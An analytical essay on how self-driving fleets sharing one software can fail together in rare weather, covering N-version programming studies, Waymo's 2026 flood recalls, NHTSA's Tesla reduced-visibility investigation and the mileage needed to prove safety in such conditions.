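The formula is simple, and its estimate can be too high or too low. Crashed cars may block the bridge and keep others off the ice, or they may become obstacles that later cars hit, raising the chance of a crash per encounter as the morning goes on. The ice may also melt or spread to ordinary streets. Still, the formula shows how an operator can limit crashes during the storm. The operator cannot repair the software in 45 minutes, but can reduce the number of cars on the road and the time they spend there.

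### More cities, more rare weather

An event that occurs once a century in a given city has a 1% chance of occurring there in any year. A company that operates in 13 cities faces a much higher chance of meeting it somewhere. If the cities' weather is independent, the chance that at least one of them has the event in a given year is

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

Over ten years, the chance is 73%. There are also many kinds of rare weather, so a large operator regularly faces events that are rare in any one city. If each city could have any of five unrelated once-in-a-century events, such as a severe ice storm or a dust storm, the chance of at least one of the 65 possible events in a given year is 48%.

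One weather system can cover several neighbouring cities, so their risks are correlated. This lowers the chance that at least one city has the event, since the events bunch together in fewer years. But it raises the chance that several cities have it at once, which is worse for the operator because the same software gap affects the cars in all of them, and the staff who would stop the cars have to deal with every city at the same time.

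Expansion can also change how common a condition is. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, propose a way to estimate the effect. They divide driving into categories. If the software has passed t tests in a category without failing, they estimate its chance of failure there as 1/(2 + t). They then weight each category by its share of the driving in the city:

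estimated chance of failure = Σ w(i) / (2 + t(i))

Suppose the software has passed 10,000 tests in ordinary weather and 8 in freezing rain. In a city where freezing rain makes up 0.01% of the driving, the formula gives about 0.00011. In a city where it makes up 1%, the formula gives about 0.0011, ten times as much for the same software. These estimates are cautious, because the formula assumes a 10% chance of failure in freezing rain only because there have been so few tests. The tenfold increase reflects how much of the company's evidence came from the first city's weather.

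### Do independently written programs fail independently?

If the danger comes from every car running the same software, an obvious remedy is to use different software. Engineers had this idea decades ago for aircraft and nuclear plants. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, two of them should fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

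Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this calculation is usually too optimistic. They imagined the whole population of programs that competent people might write for a task. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. If two programs come from this population at random, the chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)², and

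average of θ² = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard. So even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others.

The mathematics is the same as for the fleet, with programs in place of cars and difficult inputs in place of bad storms. Suppose one weather condition in a hundred is so hard that half of all driving programs would fail in it, and no program fails in the others. Each program then fails in 0.5% of conditions. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail in one condition out of 40,000, but in this example they both fail in one out of 400.

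Eckhardt and Lee gave an example in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and the hardest inputs defeat 10% of programs. A voting system would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas 5 would be enough if versions failed independently. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they made up the distribution. They also showed that if more than half of the population of programs fails on some inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them. Clear ice on a bridge could well be an input of this kind.

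Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

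Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), only 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes came from the problem itself rather than from students copying each other, since all the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed involved both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but sometimes false on a computer. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways, depending on which point is in the middle. This fault caused 231 failures in one program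 and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the programs were small, that students had written them without a disciplined process, and that the testing was inadequate. In their own experiment, with six teams and stricter rules, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

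Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two programs can fail on the same input through quite different mistakes, and simultaneous failure defeats the vote. The Los Angeles group had not reported a statistical test of whether failures coincided. A later NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did report one and also rejected independence. The complaint about students has some force, but experience did not obviously help. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

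On the narrow question of independence, Knight and Leveson seem to me clearly right.

Diversity still prevented most failures in their experiment, and they never claimed it was useless. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, on average, while three programs that voted failed on about 40. The individual failure rates imply that independent programs would have failed on about one, so voting left roughly 40 times as many failures as independence would predict.

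AI coding tools have made the experiment easy to repeat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. On 429 inputs in a million, at least two of them failed together, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Many programs from different coding systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

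Voting also reduced the average number of failures here, from 387 for one program to 131 for three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and most of the improvement appears to come from outvoting it. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it does much less about mistakes that most programs make, which rare weather is more likely to cause.

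A company also cannot easily prove that its own versions are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, because there would be too few failures to study.

### What diversity would buy a fleet

A fleet could run several software versions in each car and compare their outputs, or run a different version in each group of cars.

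Comparing answers inside a car is harder than it was for the missile program, which had one right answer for every input. If a box is lying in the road, one version may steer left around it and another right. Either plan is safe, but averaging them would steer the car into the box. A more practical design uses disagreement as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. A car could similarly slow down when its two versions disagree about the road surface. But there would be no warning if both versions mistook ice for water, and a car has no default response that is safe everywhere, as a red signal is on a railway.

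Running different versions in different cars narrows the spread in the number of crashes, though it does not prevent any particular crash. If the fleet of 1,000 cars with ρ at 0.05 is split equally between four versions, each with the same average risk as before, the average remains 10 crashes. The standard deviation falls from 22 crashes to about 12 if the versions fail in unrelated storms, but only to about 18 if cars with different versions are still half as correlated as cars with the same version.

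That is a modest benefit for the cost of developing and testing four driving systems. It also depends on the four being equally safe. If the operator knows one version is safer than the others, it will usually prevent more crashes by putting that version in every car. The main exception is a new release, whose safety is still uncertain. In that case, a staged rollout gives the fleet some temporary diversity at little cost.

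Diversity helps more if the versions perform poorly in different weather. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and shows that this lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. In driving, the most promising difference is probably in the sensors. A system that relies on cameras and one that relies on radar would perform worst in different weather. Two camera systems may have trouble in much the same weather, even if rival companies built them.

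Different systems can also fail in the same way because they share training data. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether decision-making systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, while sharing an underlying model gave mixed results that depended on how developers adapted it. His benchmarks concerned fairness, not driving, but many research groups that study driving in snow also share one small Canadian dataset. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites earlier research in which the errors of different AI models became more correlated as the models became more capable. If driving models follow this trend, failures will become rarer, but a larger share of them will be common to all the models.

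### When several car makers share a supplier

Cars from different makers may share software. Mercedes-Benz and Toyota, for example, both use driver-assistance software from the Chinese company Momenta in cars they sell in China. The trained model may still differ between makers, since each may have its own sensors, settings and software version. But where the trained model is largely the same, the N in the variance formula should count all the cars that use it, whoever made them.

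When several car makers buy the same software, a gap could also be harder to notice. If three car makers each have one crash in freezing rain, each may treat it as an isolated accident, while the supplier could see a pattern if it received all three reports. The cars are also harder to stop. A robotaxi company can call in its own fleet, but a supplier of driver assistance has no direct authority over privately owned cars. But those cars have a driver who is supposed to be watching the road, so the same gap should cause fewer crashes each time a car meets the conditions that expose it.

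### Human drivers crash together too

One objection is that human drivers share no software and still crash in large numbers in the same weather. On 11 December 1990, fog covered part of Interstate 75 near Calhoun, Tennessee. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the resulting collisions involved 99 vehicles, killed 12 people and injured 42. In the southbound lanes, a lorry ran into another that had slowed for the fog. A separate series of collisions began in the northbound lanes when a car hit another that had slowed.

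The objection is a good one because human drivers have much the same eyes and many of the same habits, so their ρ is not zero either. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, dense fog is an input on which a large share of all drivers fail. According to the finance paper, AI agents similarly retain some common risk when they all respond to a changing environment, even if each runs a different model. A fair comparison therefore sets the fleet against human drivers in the same storm, not against imaginary drivers who crash independently.

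A pile-up spreads from one vehicle to the next because each crash puts an obstacle in front of the following driver, so it needs dense traffic on one stretch of road. A software gap can cause crashes without such a chain, on twenty bridges across a city, none within sight of another, or in several cities on the same day.

Human drivers also vary more in how they respond. Some slow down early, some late, and some turn back, so they rarely all crash at the same hazard. But the Safety Board concluded that the Calhoun collisions happened because drivers reacted to the sudden loss of visibility by travelling at very different speeds. If every car in a fleet slowed to the same safe speed, the fleet's cars would avoid that problem among themselves. In mixed traffic, slowing together might make the problem worse, since the human drivers behind may not slow down.

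The most important difference favours the fleet, because every car can benefit from what one crash reveals. The survivors at Calhoun may have driven more carefully in fog afterwards, but drivers in other states learned little from the crash. A fleet operator can collect data from every car and then send a correction to all of them. Haensel and colleagues point out that pooling the data updates risk estimates much faster than one vehicle could. In the example with 13 cities, a once-in-a-century event should occur about four times in 30 years across all the cities. If the first one leads to a fix that works, the fleet suffers the harm once, while human drivers might suffer it in four cities.

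The fix comes too late for the first city, however, where the number of crashes still depends on how soon the cars stop. If the fix for ice makes the software worse in fog, every car receives that new gap too.

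## Has it happened?

It has happened in part. Every driverless car in Waymo's fleet had the same flaw in how it handled flooded roads, and in one storm at least five of them got stuck in the same city. US regulators are also investigating nine crashes in which a Tesla was using driver assistance in conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. These crashes were separate events, however, and there is no known case of many self-driving cars crashing in the same weather and killing many people.

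Neither case closely resembles the icy bridge. Waymo's car detected the water before driving into it, and each Tesla had a driver responsible for watching the road.

### The car in Salado Creek

On 20 April 2026, 4.42 inches (about 112 millimetres) of rain fell at San Antonio's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). It was the airport's third-wettest April day on record, and two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. During the rain, an empty Waymo taxi drove onto a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

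Off the Kuff's blog post *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* quotes a news report that Waymo had been operating in the city only since February, and that this was the second time in a short period that one of its cars had trouble with flooding there. The report mentions only that the earlier car struggled, so that car may have just stopped at the water's edge. If it also drove into deep water, Waymo had a warning before 20 April.

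Waymo told NHTSA in its recall filing that, on higher-speed roads, its cars may slow down but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that might be impassable. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank and did not attribute the defect to missing training data anywhere in the filing. More pictures of floods might not have helped, since the software was already detecting the water.

Several explanations are possible. The software may have underestimated the depth. It may have had no rule to stop for water that might be deep. Or it may have weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, which would explain why the defect concerns only higher-speed roads. Each would need a different repair, so the missing explanation makes it harder to judge whether a later fix addresses the right problem.

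The recall covered 3,791 cars, and the report on Off the Kuff puts the whole fleet at about 3,800. Both generations of the driving system on the road had the fault, so running two gave Waymo no protection against it. The oldest recalled cars were built in March 2022. If the flaw was there from the start, cars drove with it for four years before a flood exposed it. That is plausible, because the failure appears only in certain storms.

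### Restrictions in place of a repair

Waymo responded within hours, suspending service in San Antonio on the day of the flood. It also stopped its cars across the country from driving at times and in places where higher-speed roads were more likely to flood. It did this by changing the cars' maps and adding weather restrictions, which are rules that keep cars off certain roads, or out of service, based on forecast or observed weather. Four days later, the company's safety board decided on a recall. In mid-May, after the longest shutdown in Waymo's history, its cars were driving in San Antonio again but still not carrying passengers.

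These restrictions reduce how many cars encounter the hazard and how often. As far as the filing shows, they don't change how the cars drive, so a car that did encounter a flooded fast road might still slow down and drive in.

Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, that it was developing a final remedy. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report describing one. By late November there was no public sign of an amended report or an announcement of a final remedy, though Waymo may have filed the report without press coverage.

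Waymo listed specific software changes for another recall, which concerned cars that entered construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The new software recognises the zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one.

Even a fully described remedy may not work. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but in November California barred its cars from them after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA is examining an earlier software fix, which Waymo made in late 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Most of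 the violations occurred after the date by which Waymo says the fix was in place.

Neither problem involves weather, but both are relevant to how much a fleet gains from updating every car at once. A correction sent to 3,800 cars is worth much less if it is wrong, and with rare weather it may take years to find out. Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses every school day, but deep water on a fast road is much less common, so a failed fix for flooding could go unnoticed until the next severe storm.

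### A month later in Atlanta

The new restrictions were in force when heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were temporarily stuck (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo pointed out that the flooding came before any official advisory, but its weather monitoring also uses other inputs, and evidently those did not keep its cars off the roads in time either.

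One of the paper's journalists, Rachael Knudsen, was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. The first time, the car tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes, and then got out on its own. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge in the right-hand lane, although other cars were getting through the shallower water on the left. An agent reversed it out again, and a human driver collected Knudsen.

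This is one passenger's account, and she could not see what the software had detected. By Knudsen's account, her car entered the second flood without slowing, unlike the car in the San Antonio filing, which slowed down for the water. That suggests the software failed to detect the water or to recognize that it was deep. The first stop is also worrying, because the car's attempt to reach safety led it into more water.

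The Atlanta incidents may reflect a related weakness that Waymo's restrictions did not cover, rather than a simple failure of its fix. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, which do not include a church car park and may not include the streets in Knudsen's account. All three incidents happened to one car on one trip, which illustrates Salako and Zhao's point that a system tends to stay in a failure region once it has entered one.

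The paper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and got no answer. A weather restriction would not keep cars away from such a flood, so a car would have to rely entirely on its own ability to notice the water and stop.

After the May storms, Waymo suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026) lists only five: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. The company stopped its cars in several cities because of what a few of them had done.

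### Five cars in one morning

Waymo had more notice of the storm that reached San Francisco on Wednesday 18 November. Downtown received 2.31 inches of rain that day, nearly as much as it gets in an average November, and the most for that date since 1918. According to Infobae, Waymo had been following the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended service shortly after 11 a.m.

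Engadget describes videos, posted before the pause, of one car stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk and another idling in the road with a passenger inside. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five cars were stuck during the storm. One of them had taken the lane with the least water, a sensible choice that left it blocking the best way through for everyone else. Another passenger said that her car stopped at a flooded junction and that the company's remote operators took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane.

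This is the clearest recorded case of weather causing several self-driving cars to fail at about the same time. How serious it was depends on how many cars were still on the road, which Waymo has not made public. Five failures among fifty cars would suggest a general inability to cope with flooded streets, while five among five hundred might reflect a few unusually bad junctions. The software may also have improved since April, and the cars may have stopped because they now treated deep water as a reason not to continue, but the press accounts do not settle this.

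Waymo resumed service on Thursday but withdrew the cars again the following Monday, this time before the rain. The company cited forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to WDBO's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that the city had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel and that Waymo said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. Waymo might have paused service for the same reasons even if its cars handled floods perfectly, so the second pause is weak evidence about the software.

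### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, after finding four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with the system engaged. Sun glare, fog and airborne dust were among the causes of the poor visibility, according to the opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

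By 18 March 2026 there were nine crashes, still with one death. That day the agency closed the preliminary phase and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to its opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes such an upgrade as the step that typically precedes a recall. The number of vehicles had grown by a third in 17 months, so more cars could run into fog with the system on as the investigation continued.

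In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, it described the alleged defect as a failure of degradation detection, the software that judges whether the sensors' view is still clear enough to drive. The investigation is now less about whether cameras can see through fog than about whether the car detects when they can't and warns the driver.

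The agency found that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or did not warn the driver that the cameras were performing poorly until immediately before the crash. A warning that late is of little use, because a driver generally needs more than a second to react, and a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 27 metres each second. The agency also learned from Tesla's responses of more crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

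Tesla built its degradation detection in 2021, when it began to phase out radar. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. A fleet can learn from a crash much faster than human drivers can, as Haensel and colleagues argue, but only if the company identifies the crash and acts on it. According to NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary phase, the agency still did not know in March 2026 when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

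Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. The analysis gives no reason to expect that the update would have made a difference in the other six. Some of those six may have lacked the data for a judgement, however, so the analysis doesn't show that the update works only a third of the time.

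### What the driver was told

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could no longer cope, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

The agency asks why Tesla changed its alert for degraded driving in 2024 from red with a chime to yellow with no sound, and what tests it did on whether drivers would still notice. Tesla may have had a good reason. If the old alert went off too often, drivers would have learned to ignore it, and the agency also asks about changes to reduce false alarms and needless braking. But a silent yellow alert is easier to miss when the danger is real.

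NHTSA also quotes Tesla's public statements and asks whether they are accurate. Tesla had written on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". Elon Musk, replying to a post about its difficulties with fog, rain and direct sunlight, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Such statements are relevant to the six links because the supervising driver is the last safeguard in a Tesla, and a driver who believes them has less reason to take over when fog appears.

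The letter also comes closer than Waymo's filing to addressing whether training data was missing. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data that Tesla used to train and test two versions of its degradation detection. A very small number would support the explanation that the training data lacked rare conditions, while a large number would suggest another cause, perhaps the cameras or the threshold at which the software raises an alert. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, but it does not describe what the document contains.

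Tesla had until 12 August to answer. By late November there was no public sign of a reply, a recall or an end to the investigation. Companies can ask the agency to keep their answers confidential, so Tesla may have replied.

### Crashes missing from the count

The true number is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and crash labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A letter from Senator Markey's office raises the more troubling possibility that the most serious crashes are the most likely to be missing, because Tesla's automated reporting system receives no data from a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment.

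NHTSA is looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes crashes found in federal filings, some of which may also be related. But companies can have parts of those filings redacted, and nothing published about the three crashes connects them with bad weather, so they can't simply be added to the nine.

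The agency's definition of reduced visibility also lowers the count. It excludes conditions that the car can overcome with its own equipment, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on and darkness with the headlights on. A Tesla that hit something in a normal downpour would usually not count.

Even a complete count of crashes would omit the times when the software failed and the driver took over. Those cases are as informative about fleet risk as the crashes, because a driverless car would have had nobody to intervene.

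A complete count would also not show whether the system is worse than human drivers in fog. That comparison requires knowing how many miles Teslas drive in fog with the system on, and how often people crash on similar roads in similar fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which will help, but that mileage covers all weather. Nine crashes among three million cars could be low or very high, depending on how often drivers leave the system on when visibility drops.

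### How far each case got along the chain

| Link | Waymo, San Antonio | Waymo, San Francisco | Tesla, nine crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The software mishandles the condition | Yes | Probably, since cars got stuck | NHTSA suspects so |
| 2. Many vehicles run the same software | Yes, 3,791 | Yes | Yes, though versions differ |
| 3. Many meet the condition within a short time | One car known | At least five in a morning | No sign of it |
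| 4. The vehicles do not recognise the danger | The car detected water but did not treat it as a reason to stop | Unclear | They missed it or gave a late warning |
| 5. They drive on | Yes, more slowly | Some stopped, others may have driven in | Apparently |
| 6. No one halts the fleet in time | Waymo paused service that day | Waymo paused service that morning | The system stayed in use, with drivers as the safeguard |

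In San Antonio, nearly every step of this kind of failure happened to one Waymo car, and the damage was small partly by luck. The car had no passenger, and no other Waymo car is known to have reached deep water on a fast road before the company suspended service. A storm of the same strength could have done much more harm in a city with hundreds of Waymo cars, at an hour when most of them had passengers. Waymo suspended service quickly, but the car was in the water by then, so the suspension could only have protected the other cars.

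The Tesla crashes are missing the third link, probably because few of these cars are in the same place at once. US roads carry roughly 290 million vehicles, so the 3.2 million Teslas under investigation are about one in ninety. A fog pile-up the size of Calhoun's, which involved 99 vehicles, would on average include only about one of them, and its driver might not have the system switched on. The number would be higher where Teslas are common. Tesla's fleet is nearly a thousand times larger than Waymo's, but it is spread across a continent, while Waymo's cars work the same few streets at the same time.

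This protection depends on the cars being a small share of traffic. If one vehicle in five used the same driver assistance, a 99-vehicle pile-up would include about 20 vehicles with it, and a flaw that now causes isolated crashes would cause clusters of them.

### No mass-casualty event so far

The press accounts and official documents on these cases describe no event in which several self-driving cars crashed in the same weather and killed people. Waymo's flood incidents caused no reported deaths, and the Tesla investigation involved one death, that of a pedestrian.

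Three Waymo cars entered the same active construction zone in one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban, WDBO reported. Waymo said that there were no collisions or injuries. Weather was not involved, but this is the closest case to a group of cars driving into danger together. It shows that cars in a fleet can also fail by driving where they should not, instead of stopping in large numbers as Baidu's cars did and as Waymo's did during the power cut.

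The absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because driverless fleets of this size are new. If a fleet like Waymo's should expect one mass-casualty event in 20 years, it would still have a 90% chance of getting through any two years without one. A smaller event could also be hard to spot in the public data, because companies report crashes one at a time. If three Teslas hit stopped traffic in the same fog on different roads, someone would have to compare the times and places to see that the crashes were related, and the published reports may not give those details in full.

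### A good average and a bad storm

Waymo's main argument for the safety of its cars is their overall record. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that, according to company data from 170 million miles of autonomous driving, the cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If that means one-thirteenth as many such crashes per mile, the reduction is about 92%. Waymo also says it outperforms statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries.

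To compare a robotaxi fleet with human drivers, an analyst divides each group's crashes of a given type by the miles it drove. The hard part is choosing the human drivers, who should be driving on similar streets in the same cities, since freeway miles have fewer crashes with pedestrians than city miles. The definition of a crash should also be the same for both groups. People do not report many minor collisions to the police, whereas a robotaxi records everything, so the robotaxi could look worse than it is if the analyst ignores unreported crashes, or better than it is if the analyst overcorrects for them.

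The figures also come from the company. The Los Angeles Times independently analyzed NHTSA's crash data and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo's cars caused no injuries. This agrees with the company's account, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem because it gives the share of incidents that were harmless, not the number per mile. A fleet could have a high share of harmless incidents simply because it has many minor collisions. The data also include serious incidents. In January, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies are investigating.

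Moderate errors in the benchmark would not erase a reduction as large as 92%, so Waymo's cars are quite plausibly much safer than human drivers in ordinary conditions. But we can infer little about rare weather from this average, because so few of the 170 million miles were driven in it.

A driverless fleet's published average would hardly change even if the fleet were much more dangerous than human drivers in rare weather. Suppose that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 1. Over 170 million miles, that is 680 crashes for the humans and 170 for the fleet, a reduction of 75%. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000 is on a flooded road, where the fleet has 1,000 injury crashes per million miles. The fleet would have 17 crashes on its 17,000 flooded miles, which would raise its total to 187 and lower the reduction to 72.5%. If human drivers had 100 injury crashes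 per million flooded miles, the fleet would be ten times as dangerous as they are in a flood.

If all 17 of those crashes happened in a single storm, the record would show no problem until that day. Mileage is also a poor measure of the evidence, because a thousand cars in the same flood are closer to one test of the software than to a thousand.

Pauses also affect the comparison with human drivers. When Waymo takes its cars off the road before a storm, its record excludes those hours, while the human figures include people who drove through the storm. This improves Waymo's average without making the software any better at driving in floods. Pausing still improves safety by keeping the taxis off flooded roads. But some passengers will travel by other means, and in Atlanta the human driver who rescued Knudsen was out in the same rain.

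The San Antonio incident also shows that a serious failure can leave the average unchanged. A flood carried away an empty car and injured nobody, so the incident doesn't add to Waymo's count of injury crashes.

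## Can test driving show that rare weather is handled?

Test driving can show how well software copes with weather common on the test routes. It shows much less about rare weather, because test cars drive few miles in it and only those miles are direct evidence of how the software copes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same chance, p, of crashing in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is then

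(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

If p is large, a long run without a crash would take extraordinary luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and rule out any p that would make the clean run less likely than that. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the largest p they cannot rule out is

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the crash rate of a car that has not yet crashed. After 3,000 miles without a crash, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once per 1,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower.

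Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover them. Their own formula is the exact version of the rule:

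n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence, 0.95 in this case, and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test, that every mile carries the same independent risk, and that the human death rate is known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock meant 275 million miles as a minimum. If deaths occur and the aim is to measure the rate to within 20%, the test would need 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

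In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list discussion among safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His point about fleet size is reasonable. *Waymo’s next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers* cites a company figure of 200 million miles in more than ten cities, so 275 million now looks achievable, but a bigger fleet does not encounter ice more often per mile.

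### Two thousand miles of freezing rain

Suppose a fleet drives one in every 100,000 miles in freezing rain. After 200 million miles, the cars will have driven 2,000 miles in it. If they had no crashes in those miles, the upper limit on their crash rate in freezing rain is 3/2,000 per mile, or one crash per 667 miles.

That is a very weak limit. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers in the US have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. Suppose freezing rain makes them a hundred times as likely to crash, or one crash per 5,260 miles. The fleet could crash nearly eight times as often as that and still have a 5% chance of recording no crashes. To show that it was no worse than the human drivers, it would need to drive about 15,800 miles in freezing rain without a crash. If one mile in 100,000 has freezing rain, that takes 1.6 billion miles of ordinary driving.

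Another 100 million miles in Phoenix would add almost nothing to the 2,000 miles. The operator could count them only by assuming that a mile in sunshine tests the software as hard as a mile on ice, and that assumption is what's in doubt. Yet Gizmodo points out that robotaxi companies have historically worked in places without snow. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example, testing in summer to predict the following winter, to illustrate a change in conditions that could change the failure rate.

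### Driving where the snow is

A company can collect the missing miles much faster by testing where the weather is common. If 20 cars each drive 100 miles a day in snow for 30 days, they cover 60,000 miles. If they have no crashes, that supports an upper limit of one crash per 20,000 miles in snow. Engineers can then weight the result by the share of a city's driving that happens in snow, as in Haensel and colleagues' method.

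Waymo told Fortune (2017) that it had tested in cold weather since 2012. Waymo (2025) says it prepared for heavier snow in Minneapolis by testing in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, the Sierra Nevada and upstate New York. Waymo's *Back to Boston* (2026) reports that the company was validating its sixth-generation system in some of the snowiest cities in the country. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that the fifth generation can handle cold and light snow, while engineers are designing the sixth for severe winters. In the same article, Waymo's Chen estimates that snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent.

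According to Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025), the company supplements road tests with closed courses, where engineers teach the system to respond to a loss of traction on ice, and with simulations of events such as a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans.

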